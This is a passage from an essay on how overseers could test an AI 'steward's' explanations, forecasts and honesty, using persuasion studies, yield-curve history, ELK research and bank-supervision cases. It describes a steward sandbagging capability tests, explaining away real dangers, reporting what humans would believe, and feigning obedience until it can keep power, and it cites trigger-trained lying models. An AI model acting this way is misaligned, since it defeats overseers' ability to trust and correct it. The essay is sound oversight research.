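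By contrast, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, found that many people are good at rejecting false explanations. Their participants chose between two advisers who recommended different investments. Each adviser had a causal model of how the investment, the payoff and two other quantities affected one another. Participants could consult up to 18 charts of the correlations in the data. About three fifths consistently rejected models that contradicted the data, and worked out for themselves which charts to look at. Another fifth caught only contradictions visible without holding a third quantity constant. The last fifth made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes did not change these results.

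The two experiments set different tasks, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants could look for a contradiction, such as a correlation that a model predicted but the data lacked. In Barron and Fries's experiment, ten successes and failures rarely rule out a story completely, so investors had to judge which of two stories was more probable. Ambuehl and Thysen think their participants did well because they could reason about whether a relationship existed rather than how large it was. Judging a warning of a rare disaster will usually resemble the investors' harder task, because there are too few data to contradict any theory outright.

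When Ambuehl and Thysen's participants could not tell which model was right, most of them chose cautiously to avoid the worst outcome. Overseers who do the same might heed a disputed warning. But a steward could also claim that removing it would lead to the worst outcome, and caution would then favour keeping it.

There is less reason to expect untrained people to penalize a model for being flexible. *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024), which reports an earlier experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen, found that a preference for more complex models was more common than a preference for simpler ones. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite another experiment, by Aina and Schneider, in which most participants put all their belief in the model that fitted best, and few weighed the models against each other as in the table of drills.

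None of these experiments reproduces the position of a steward's overseers. The persuaders were people, or models that the researchers had written. The participants had no staff to test an explanation for them, worked with a known set of possible stories, and decided within a single session. A parliament with its own economists might do much better, or it might do worse if it had relied on the same adviser for twenty years and come to trust it.

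### AI systems as persuaders

AI systems are already better than skilled people at some kinds of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

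The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. After coaching that let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, it still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

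The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters, though it still raised agreement by nearly ten points.

These results show that a capable system can change people's opinions in a quarter of an hour, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. They do not directly test model persuasion, because the AI gave people facts and arguments that were often new to them, whereas a steward explaining away a warning would reinterpret figures the overseers already had. The questions were about policies and donations, not forecasts that could prove right or wrong, so the results do not show how often the AI led people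 into error. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, but the experiments included nobody whose job was to check what the AI said.

Overseers could copy the limits that removed the AI's lead, for example by accepting only short written explanations and taking weeks to consider them. That should help against a steward that overwhelms people with information. It would do little against the explanation of the five drills, where the steward argued only that the training had changed after the second drill.

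## When a steward's explanation is correct, and how overseers might tell

Overseers who refused to listen to any explanations, to avoid being misled, would act on many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the situations they monitor are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 80% of the dangerous situations and 20% of the safe ones. In 1,000 situations, it would sound in 80 dangerous ones and 180 safe ones. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of danger from 10% to 31% (80/260), and overseers who suspended a programme after every alarm would be stopping something harmless more than two times in three.

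Someone who understands the system well can often tell that an alarm is false. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. If his commanders had trusted the alarm over his explanation, they might have started a nuclear war.

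A steward with a better model of the world may also see dangers that the indicators miss. In the earlier example of the merged power companies, the overseers' only indicator improved while the risk rose, and an honest steward could have told them so. Such a warning deserves particular attention if acting on it would reduce the steward's power, since the steward would then have little reason to invent it. A warning that disaster will follow the steward's dismissal deserves less attention, because the steward would have a reason to invent it.

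Overseers therefore have good reason to listen to a steward's explanations, provided they can tell which are correct. Economists have twice had to judge much the same explanation of the same alarm, and it seemed reasonable both times.

### Two inversions of the yield curve

The yield curve shows the interest rates on government bonds that mature at different dates. Long-term bonds usually pay more than short-term ones. When they pay less, the curve is inverted, which many investors treat as a warning of recession. The Canadian bank BMO says the curve inverted six to 17 months before each of the seven US recessions from 1969 until the pandemic.

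The warning depends on a theory about why the curve inverts. A ten-year yield consists of the average short-term rate that investors expect over the ten years plus a term premium, the extra return they want for the risk of holding a long bond. Investors who foresee a recession expect the central bank to cut rates, which lowers that average. But the curve can also invert because the premium has shrunk. Suppose short-term bonds pay 5% and investors expect that rate to average 4.5% over the next ten years. With a premium of one percentage point, ten-year bonds pay 5.5% and the curve slopes upwards. Without a premium, they pay 4.5% and the curve is inverted, even though investors expect the same short-term rates.

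By March 2006 the US yield curve was nearly flat, but the new chair of the Federal Reserve did not expect a significant slowdown. In a speech, *Reflections on the Yield Curve and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke (2006) argued that a fall in the term premium stimulates the economy by making long-term borrowing cheaper. He added that interest rates had been much higher before earlier recessions, that financial markets were calm, and that companies were paying little extra interest on their debts.

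Bernanke had respectable research behind him. Wright (2006), in *The Yield Curve and Predicting Recessions*, found that forecasts improved when they used the level of short-term rates as well as the slope of the curve. According to Econbrowser's *The yield curve and predicting recessions* (2006), with a completely flat curve Wright's simpler model put the chance of a recession within a year at 61%, while his fuller model put it at only 28% when the Fed's policy rate was 4.5%, as it was when Bernanke spoke. But the post also calculated that a couple more rate rises would push the fuller model's estimate back up. The Fed did keep raising rates, and by November an estimate from Wright's model had reached 47%.

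The yield curve inverted in August 2006. In *Signal or Noise?* (2008), Rosenberg and Maurer of the New York Fed tested Bernanke's kind of explanation by separating the curve into expected interest rates and the term premium. From August 2006 to May 2007, the standard model put the chance of recession at between 26% and 37%. A second model, which used only expected interest rates, never put it above 18%. They found some evidence that the second model was more accurate, but they had only six past recessions to test it on and could not measure the premium precisely.

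They wrote in a July 2008 article that the near future would probably show which model was better. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008) later reported that a recession had begun in December 2007, seven months before the article appeared. The recession lasted 18 months, longer than any other US recession since the Second World War.

Bernanke may still have been right about the yield curve. Backus and Wright (2007), in *Cracking the Conundrum*, judged a fall in the term premium to be the most likely reason why long-term rates had stayed low. But explaining a warning sign does not rule out danger. The danger in 2007 came from mortgage lending and the banks that had financed it. In hindsight, the markets that reassured Bernanke were calm partly because investors had not noticed that danger.

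The curve inverted again in November 2022, and on past timing a recession should have begun by April 2024, according to BMO. In July 2023 short-term yields were more than 1.5 percentage points above long-term ones, close to the biggest gap in four decades (Fortune, 2023). Jan Hatzius, the chief economist at Goldman Sachs, still put the chance of a recession within a year at 20%, when the median forecaster in a Wall Street Journal survey put it at 54%. Like Bernanke, he argued that the term premium was unusually low, and he added that the Fed might cut rates simply because inflation was falling. He also thought that using the curve to support pessimistic forecasts was circular, since investors had probably priced in the same pessimism.

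The alarm seems to have been false this time. As of August 2026, NBER had dated no US recession after the one in 2020. Its committee works slowly, but it has had enough time to identify a recession in 2023 or 2024. By December 2024, an economist at Northern Trust had listed the yield curve among the things that misled forecasters, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2026, Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) described the economy as already running at roughly full capacity.

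| | 2006 | 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve inverted | August 2006 | November 2022 |
| Higher estimate of recession risk | up to 37% | 54% |
| Lower estimate, discounting the curve | below 18% | 20% |
| What followed | Recession from December 2007 | No recession |

These two cases show very little about whether to believe such explanations in general. The recession after 2006 favours the higher estimate by 37 to 18, or about 2 to 1. The absence of one after 2022 favours the lower estimate by 80 to 46, or about 1.7 to 1. Together they favour the higher estimates by only about 1.2 to 1. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover slightly different periods and the survey forecasters had other reasons for pessimism. Someone who remembered only one of the cases would conclude either that one should never explain away an inversion (2006) or that one always should (2023).

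Even the yield curve's correct predictions may overstate its reliability. Some measures of the curve inverted in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. Engstrom and Sharpe (2022), in *(Don't Fear) The Yield Curve, Reprise*, point out that the COVID-19 pandemic caused the recession and had nothing to do with the inversion, yet statistical studies will count the inversion as a correct prediction.

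### What an explanation is worth

How much an explanation should reassure overseers depends on how often the steward could have produced one just as convincing if the danger had been real. Return to the alarm that raises the probability of danger to 31%. Suppose the steward can offer a convincing explanation in 95% of the safe cases, and let *e* be the share of dangerous cases in which it could also offer one. Then

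P(danger | alarm, explanation) = 0.08*e* / (0.08*e* + 0.18 × 0.95)

The 0.08 is the share of all situations that are dangerous and set off the alarm, and the 0.18 is the share that are safe and set it off. The last column of the table gives the probability of danger if the steward tries to explain the alarm but convinces no one.

| Dangerous cases the steward could explain away | Danger after a convincing explanation | Danger if no explanation convinces |
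|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 89% |
| 50% | 19% | 82% |
| 90% | 30% | 47% |

If the steward could explain away only 10% of real dangers, a convincing explanation should nearly rule out danger. If it could explain away 90% of them, the same explanation should lower the probability of danger only from 31% to 30%. The better the steward is at explaining dangers away, the weaker the evidence each explanation provides. An extremely persuasive steward therefore could not reassure its overseers by argument alone, even if it were honest.

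Overseers can make accepted explanations better evidence of safety by applying stricter standards, but only if those standards reject a larger share of false explanations than of true ones. Suppose overseers originally accepted the steward's explanations in 90% of dangerous cases. Stricter reviewers then accept half as many explanations as before in safe cases and a tenth as many in dangerous ones. An accepted explanation would now lower the probability of danger to 8%. However, more than half of the false alarms would remain unexplained, and the overseers would have to investigate them in some other way.

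To estimate *e*, overseers could give the steward simulated cases that they know are dangerous, ask it to argue that each one is safe, and count how often it convinces reviewers who don't know the answer. But a steward that wanted to mislead people later would have reason to argue badly during the test, because overseers would give its later explanations more weight if it scored low. Overseers can therefore believe a high score, but a low one might only mean that the steward held back.

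Skill alone does not determine *e*. A highly skilled explainer would rarely explain away a real danger if it offered only explanations it believed and was seldom wrong about danger. The value of its explanations would then depend on its honesty and judgment, not on limits to its skill. So the overseers would like to know whether the steward is reporting what it knows.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

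Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the forecast footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they like best.

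Some of those actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look perfect, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must somehow represent that somebody will tamper with the camera. The aim is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to read this information and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

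People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both give the same answer about a burglary that anyone can follow. If a thief has tampered with the camera in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

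Training can't easily separate a direct translator from a human simulator, because it rewards answers and the two give identical answers in every training case. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes, while the direct translator is marked down for correct answers. Adding more cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want people to depend on installing sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

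A steward that worked like a human simulator would answer questions about an alarm with whatever overseers would conclude from the evidence they could see. If a dangerous region and a safe one looked the same to them, it would explain both alarms equally well. In the calculation above, *e* would then be about 95%, the same as for safe cases, so its explanations would not help overseers tell the two apart. The steward need not intend to deceive anyone, since training could produce this behaviour by rewarding answers that people judged correct.

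In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main approaches. One approach rewarded answers that vary with what is really happening, since a human simulator answers the same way whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the states of the vault that fit the footage. Another approach trained a reporter to give answers that help a second AI system with some task. But the reporter could pass information to that system through its choice of words while still misleading people.

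ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case. Its counterexamples show how a method could fail but not how often it would, so some of the proposals it rejected might work on real systems. Still, no published training method is known to meet ARC's standard. ARC has since turned to more basic mathematical work on explaining what a neural network does, partly in the hope of detecting when a system produces a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason.

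Experiments on language models have been more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. On questions harder than the training questions, their best probe recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the models' false answers. The method worked because the models still represented the truth internally while giving false answers.

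*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) gives a reason for caution about methods that look for knowledge inside a model without any correct answers to learn from. When the researchers added a fictional character's opinion to the text, a probe could detect that opinion instead of the truth, because the opinion was more prominent in the model's activity. This resembles the confusion between the direct translator and the human simulator.

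In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then tried several ways of discovering it. Writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue was one of the simplest methods and one of the most effective.

In all these experiments the researchers could check their results because they knew the right answer. Overseers asking about the risk of collapse in forty years could not. They might train a probe on power failures and apply it to collapse, but they could not tell whether it was still detecting the steward's beliefs or had begun to detect what people would think.

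Even if overseers could learn everything the steward believes, the steward might be wrong. There is no reason to think Bernanke was hiding anything in 2006. Reading his mind perfectly would have confirmed that he did not expect a significant slowdown, but it would not have revealed that a recession was coming.

### Predictions staked in advance

Overseers can test an explanation they don't fully understand by checking its predictions. For example, a mechanic may not be able to follow the manufacturer's account of a fault in an unfamiliar engine, but can still replace the part identified as faulty and check whether the noise stops.

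Suppose a region has failed a drill, and the steward blames bad weather. After hearing this, the overseers think there is a 30% chance that the region is fragile. They ask the steward to commit to a prediction, and it predicts that the region will fail at most one of the next ten drills in good weather. If bad weather was the cause, the region has a 5% chance of failing each of these drills. If the region is fragile, the chance is 30%. The prediction therefore has a 91% chance of succeeding if the weather was to blame, but only a 15% chance if the region is fragile. If it succeeds, the overseers' estimate of the chance that the region is fragile falls from 30% to between 6% and 7%. If it fails, their estimate rises to 81%.

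In this example the overseers learn far more from the prediction than from the explanation, and the steward's skill at arguing doesn't affect the result. The prediction also avoids the main trick of model persuasion, which is to fit an explanation to results that are already known. But the steward must not be able to influence the outcome, for example by sending extra engineers to the region on the days of the drills. The overseers should therefore choose the dates themselves and have other people record the results.

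The arguments over the yield curve show why the timing matters. After the recession predicted for 2023 didn't happen, economists trying to explain why found that adding data on the cost of private debt would have greatly reduced the predicted risk. *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?* (Angry Bear, 2024) treats such additions with caution unless there is an economic reason for them or they make a testable prediction.

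In March 2022, Engstrom and Sharpe of the Federal Reserve argued that to predict recessions, people should ignore the popular comparison of two-year and ten-year bonds and watch a spread based on expected interest rates over the next year and a half. That spread was wide, which suggested little risk. Kenan Institute's *This Reliable Economic Indicator Is Still Flashing Green* cited a model based on it that put the chance of recession within a year at 0.01%. But Engstrom and Sharpe also wrote that the spread might later fall for a harmless reason, if lower inflation allowed the Fed to stop raising rates. The spread turned negative later in 2022, inflation fell, and no recession came. Because they named the harmless cause beforehand, their explanation deserves more credit than an identical one first offered in 2024 would.

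Bernanke could have committed to a prediction too. His case rested partly on calm markets and cheap corporate borrowing, so he might have predicted that both would last through 2007. Markets became turbulent in August of that year, four months before the recession began and more than a year before the worst of the banking crisis. The failed prediction would have given people a reason to stop relying on his argument, though it would not have shown them what was coming.

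### Choosing questions on which theories disagree

A successful prediction is good evidence only if the rival theory predicted something else. A steward could build an impressive record by predicting things that everyone expects, such as that most hospitals will have electricity next month. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has developed a method called conditional trees for finding more useful questions. Researchers ask experts which events in the next few years would most change their view of a long-run outcome. They then ask how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event did or did not happen.

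With invented numbers, suppose the overseers think there is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of a country's institutions this century. Here are two questions that they could settle within five years:

| Event | Chance it happens | Long-run risk if it does | Long-run risk if it doesn't | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts half of all new laws | 50% | 12% | 8% | 2 points |
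| The steward delays an order to hand back a ministry | 10% | 46% | 6% | 7.2 points |

Both rows average to the original 10%, as they must. The second question is more informative, even though the steward will probably not delay. The estimate falls by four points if the steward hands the ministry back promptly and rises by 36 if it delays.

FRI tested the method on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-run questions), which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This result measures how much the forecasters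 expected to learn, and nobody will know for decades whether the questions distinguished dangerous futures from safe ones.

The method has also produced a more discouraging result. FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to bring their views closer. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. When people disagree about the distant future but expect much the same from the next few years, no short-run question will do much to settle their dispute.

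Overseers might do somewhat better with a steward, since they can arrange events as well as wait for them. For instance, they could order it, without warning, to hand back a ministry. A steward that intended eventually to keep power might obey every such order until it no longer had to, so good behaviour would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. The 6% in the second row depends on how likely the overseers think such patience is.

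### How far a forecasting record reaches

A steward that has forecast well for years may still be unreliable about the distant future. The best evidence on this comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), in which Tetlock and colleagues analysed predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

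Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than experts in other fields did, but they had no such advantage in predicting border changes. Accuracy declined faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. So short-run skill can be a sign of longer-run skill on the same subject. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and seldom, which made forecasting easier. An AI steward would be changing the institutions it made forecasts about, probably much faster than the things in the study changed.

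AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a test called ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101. FRI estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. In summer 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, ahead of most of the people who took part.

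Even if a steward forecast far better than any of these systems over a few months, that would be weak evidence that its forecasts for the next fifty years were accurate. Suppose it puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while a critic puts it at 1%. Over fifty years, the steward's estimate implies a 5% chance of catastrophe and the critic's implies 39%. As with the safe and dangerous stewards compared earlier, a clean record would do little to show who was right, because it would take 77 years without a catastrophe to favour the steward's estimate by 2 to 1. A thousand excellent forecasts about harvests and elections would not help much either, because they don't test the steward's understanding of catastrophic risk.

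FRI has some direct evidence that short-run accuracy does little to settle long-run disputes. In 2022 it held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction and answered many questions about the next few years. When it checked the short-run answers in 2025, it found that the more accurate participants' views about extinction did not differ systematically from those of the less accurate.

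A good record is also weak evidence of honesty on questions that nobody can check. Whatever its aims, a steward has good reason to be accurate when people will learn the answer next month, because they would trust it less if it were wrong. It could answer all such questions honestly and slant only its estimates for the distant future. A bad record is more informative, since a steward that often fails at questions about next year is unlikely to understand the next fifty years. Overseers can therefore use staked predictions to rule out poor theories even when they cannot confirm a good one. But they need rival theories to write the questions, and they can't rely on the steward to supply the theory that would expose its own mistakes.

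## What independent modelling by public institutions has achieved

Governments already supervise organizations that know their own business better than any official does. A finance ministry knows its budget better than parliament does, a bank knows its borrowers better than its regulator does, and a reactor designer knows the reactor better than the inspectors do. All of them benefit if their supervisors believe the risks are low. Overseers of an AI steward would be in a similar position, though at a much greater disadvantage.

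A supervisor that wants its own view of the risk needs four things:

- data of its own, which the supervised party can't select or alter
- models of its own, so that it doesn't have to borrow the supervised party's theory to interpret the data
- expert staff of its own, who can run the models and whose careers don't depend on the supervised party
- authority to act on the result, for example by making a bank raise money or keeping a reactor shut

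A supervisor can have some of these without the others. The auditors who visited Bhopal two years before the leak found most of the dangerous practices, but nobody had to act on their report.

### Forecasts of government budgets

An optimistic growth forecast raises expected tax revenue, which lets a government cut taxes or spend more while still promising to balance its budget. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, studied official forecasts in 33 countries. On average they were too optimistic about growth and the budget balance. The bias was larger in booms, and it was larger for forecasts three years ahead than for shorter ones. *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* (de Rugy) charts Frankel's average errors in the budget balance as 0.2% of GDP at one year, 0.8% at two years and 1.5% at three. According to NBER's *Over-Optimism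 in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011), Frankel argues that this optimism encouraged tax cuts and spending and so contributed to deficits.

The difficulty of distant forecasts would by itself produce larger errors in both directions, not a larger average error in one. Bad luck may explain some of the bias, since a worldwide financial crisis during the period would have made even honest forecasters look optimistic. It does not easily explain the forecasts made in the eurozone, whose rules limited deficits to 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most eurozone governments, even when they were over the limit, forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would get back under it. The rule seems to have made the bias worse, presumably because governments making an honest forecast would have had to admit that they expected to break it.

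Chile found a way to limit this kind of wishful thinking. Since 2000 its governments have based their budget targets on the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export, were at their long-run levels. Independent experts estimate those levels. For copper, each expert forecasts the average price over the next ten years, and the government averages the forecasts after dropping the highest and lowest.

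Suppose, with invented figures, that copper sells for $4 a pound, that the government earns $2 billion a year for each dollar of the price, and that the target is a structural balance of zero. If the experts put the long-run price at $3, the government must treat $2 billion of this year's revenue as temporary and save it. A finance minister who could set the long-run price at $3.80 would have to save only $0.4 billion, leaving another $1.6 billion to spend, and nobody could refute the higher figure for years.

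Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts were not overly optimistic, even in booms. The country ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002–7 and could then afford to support its economy in the recession of 2008–9. Chile's experts had little data of their own and needed no elaborate model. The arrangement worked because independent experts made the judgment most open to wishful thinking, and the government had to use their answer. Still, this is one country, and a government willing to bind itself in this way might have made fairly honest forecasts anyway.

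Many other countries have since created fiscal councils, public bodies that assess or produce budget forecasts independently of ministers. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that European Union countries with a council tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. Here too, the councils may not be the cause, since careful governments may be more likely to set one up.

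Britain's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has produced the official forecasts since 2010, although it relies on government departments for much of the underlying data and analysis. In September 2022 the chancellor announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene, and the chancellor lost his job within weeks. The missing forecast was only one reason for the panic, but Parliament later passed a law to ensure that the OBR assesses any package that large. Although independence removed a political motive for optimism, it did not give the OBR a better theory of productivity, and the OBR overestimated productivity growth for most of the 2010s.

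### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to raise part of their funding from shareholders. This money is called capital, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the international Basel rules, the basic requirement for a loan is

capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan

Under the 1988 rules, most company loans had a risk weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, however risky the borrower was. The Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let large banks use their own models instead. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this estimate into a risk weight. At a risk weight of 50%, the bank needs only €4 million for the same loan. Supervisors had to approve every model, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of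 parameters.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks made these estimates honestly. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models. Each of the 45 moved its loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years it had loans under both the old and new systems. It reported default probabilities for all of them, but only the estimates for the transferred loans affected how much capital it needed.

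The averages for 2008 to 2012 look suspicious:

| | Loans where the estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The banks reported less risk on the transferred loans but charged those borrowers more, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. Since the two groups contained different borrowers, Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one that had transferred its loan and one that had not. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower, enough to cut the capital requirement for a loan to a typical company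 by 12.5–17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the transferred loans, an increase of 76%.

The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities than better-capitalized banks did for the same companies. The reported probability for an existing borrower did not change significantly when its loan moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old estimates. In 2009, the understatement was about 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. They acknowledge other possible explanations,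 but in all of them the reform left these banks less able to absorb losses.

The models that understated risk were also better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones. A bank could therefore rank its borrowers well by risk and still underestimate the risk of every one. Similarly, a steward might identify exactly which regions are most fragile and still understate the danger in all of them.

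The German supervisors had authority and skilled staff. They also had excellent data, since the central bank's credit register recorded every large loan and whether the borrower defaulted. But they did not have their own estimate of how likely each company was to default. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for companies with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so the evidence is thin.

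### A floor under the models

International regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's models could reduce its requirement. The limit, which they agreed in 2017, was perhaps the most contentious part of the package, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized* explains that a bank's requirement can't fall below 72.5% of what it would be under the standardised approach, which uses risk weights that regulators set. In other words,

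requirement = the larger of (model result) and (0.725 × standardised result)

Suppose the standardised result for a bank is €10 billion. If its own models produce €8 billion, it needs €8 billion. If they produce €6 billion, it needs €7.25 billion, which is the floor, and more optimistic models would not lower that figure. The supervisor doesn't have to find the flaw in the models or win an argument about them. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* cites official projections that the floor will determine the requirement for almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

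The floor limits the damage from bad models without correcting them. In the German data, the average risk weight on the transferred loans was about 80% of the average on the others, which is above the 72.5% floor. The comparison is rough, because the loans differed and regulators have since revised the standard weights, but it suggests that the floor would have missed much of the understatement and caught mainly the most aggressive banks. A floor also brings back a problem the models were meant to solve, because a bank at the floor can replace a safe loan with a riskier one in the same category and earn more interest without needing more capital.

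### A public stress test that nobody updated

Regulators can also build their own models. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) spent almost a decade developing a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. The test estimated whether the companies could survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a sharp rise or fall in interest rates. When it came into use in 2002, admirers called it "state of the art", and three prominent economists concluded that a company that met its standard had effectively no risk of insolvency.

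Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held far more capital than OFHEO's stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. Both were insolvent by September 2008, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the test's model for 30-year mortgages in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. OFHEO had fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices had changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted at four to five times the rate the model predicted.

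When Frame and colleagues refitted the same model every quarter with recent data, its predicted defaults began to rise substantially in 2005. If the test had included some extra variables, such as credit scores, and assumed the fall in house prices that followed, it would have shown by the end of 2006 that the companies had too little capital for these mortgages. OFHEO had instead assumed that house prices would rise slightly for two and a half years before falling. The test also covered only mortgages already on the companies' books, and more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. An assessment of what a steward has done so far would similarly miss the risks in what it does next.

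OFHEO had a model and staff but weak authority. It could not set minimum capital standards, and Congress decided its budget every year. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, the agency's initial 2005 budget required it to replace its director before receiving the money. The law also required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, and to consult the public before changing it. Frame and colleagues think these requirements discouraged updates, and that the companies could have used the published details to take risks that the test did not measure well.

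Congress had separately set a simple capital minimum of 2.5% of the companies' own assets plus 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed. This was stricter than the test, which required Freddie Mac to hold less than 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while the simple minimum required between 3% and 4.5%. Even the simple minimum was far too low, so the companies failed. A minimum that doesn't depend on a model can still work when the model is wrong, but only if it is set high enough.

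### Should a supervisor publish its model?

The US Federal Reserve runs its own stress test of large banks and uses the results to decide how much extra capital each must hold. In 2026 it tested 32 banks against an imaginary recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed has its own models and staff, but much of its data comes from the banks. For years it did not fully disclose its models, and banks complained that they could not see why their capital requirements changed.

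In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and take public comments on them, and it released detailed documentation the same day (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Bowman, 2025). She objected that results had varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. She expected public feedback to make the models more reliable, but regretted that the Fed had acted only when a lawsuit became inevitable. The trade groups that had sued welcomed the opportunity for anyone to review the models (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

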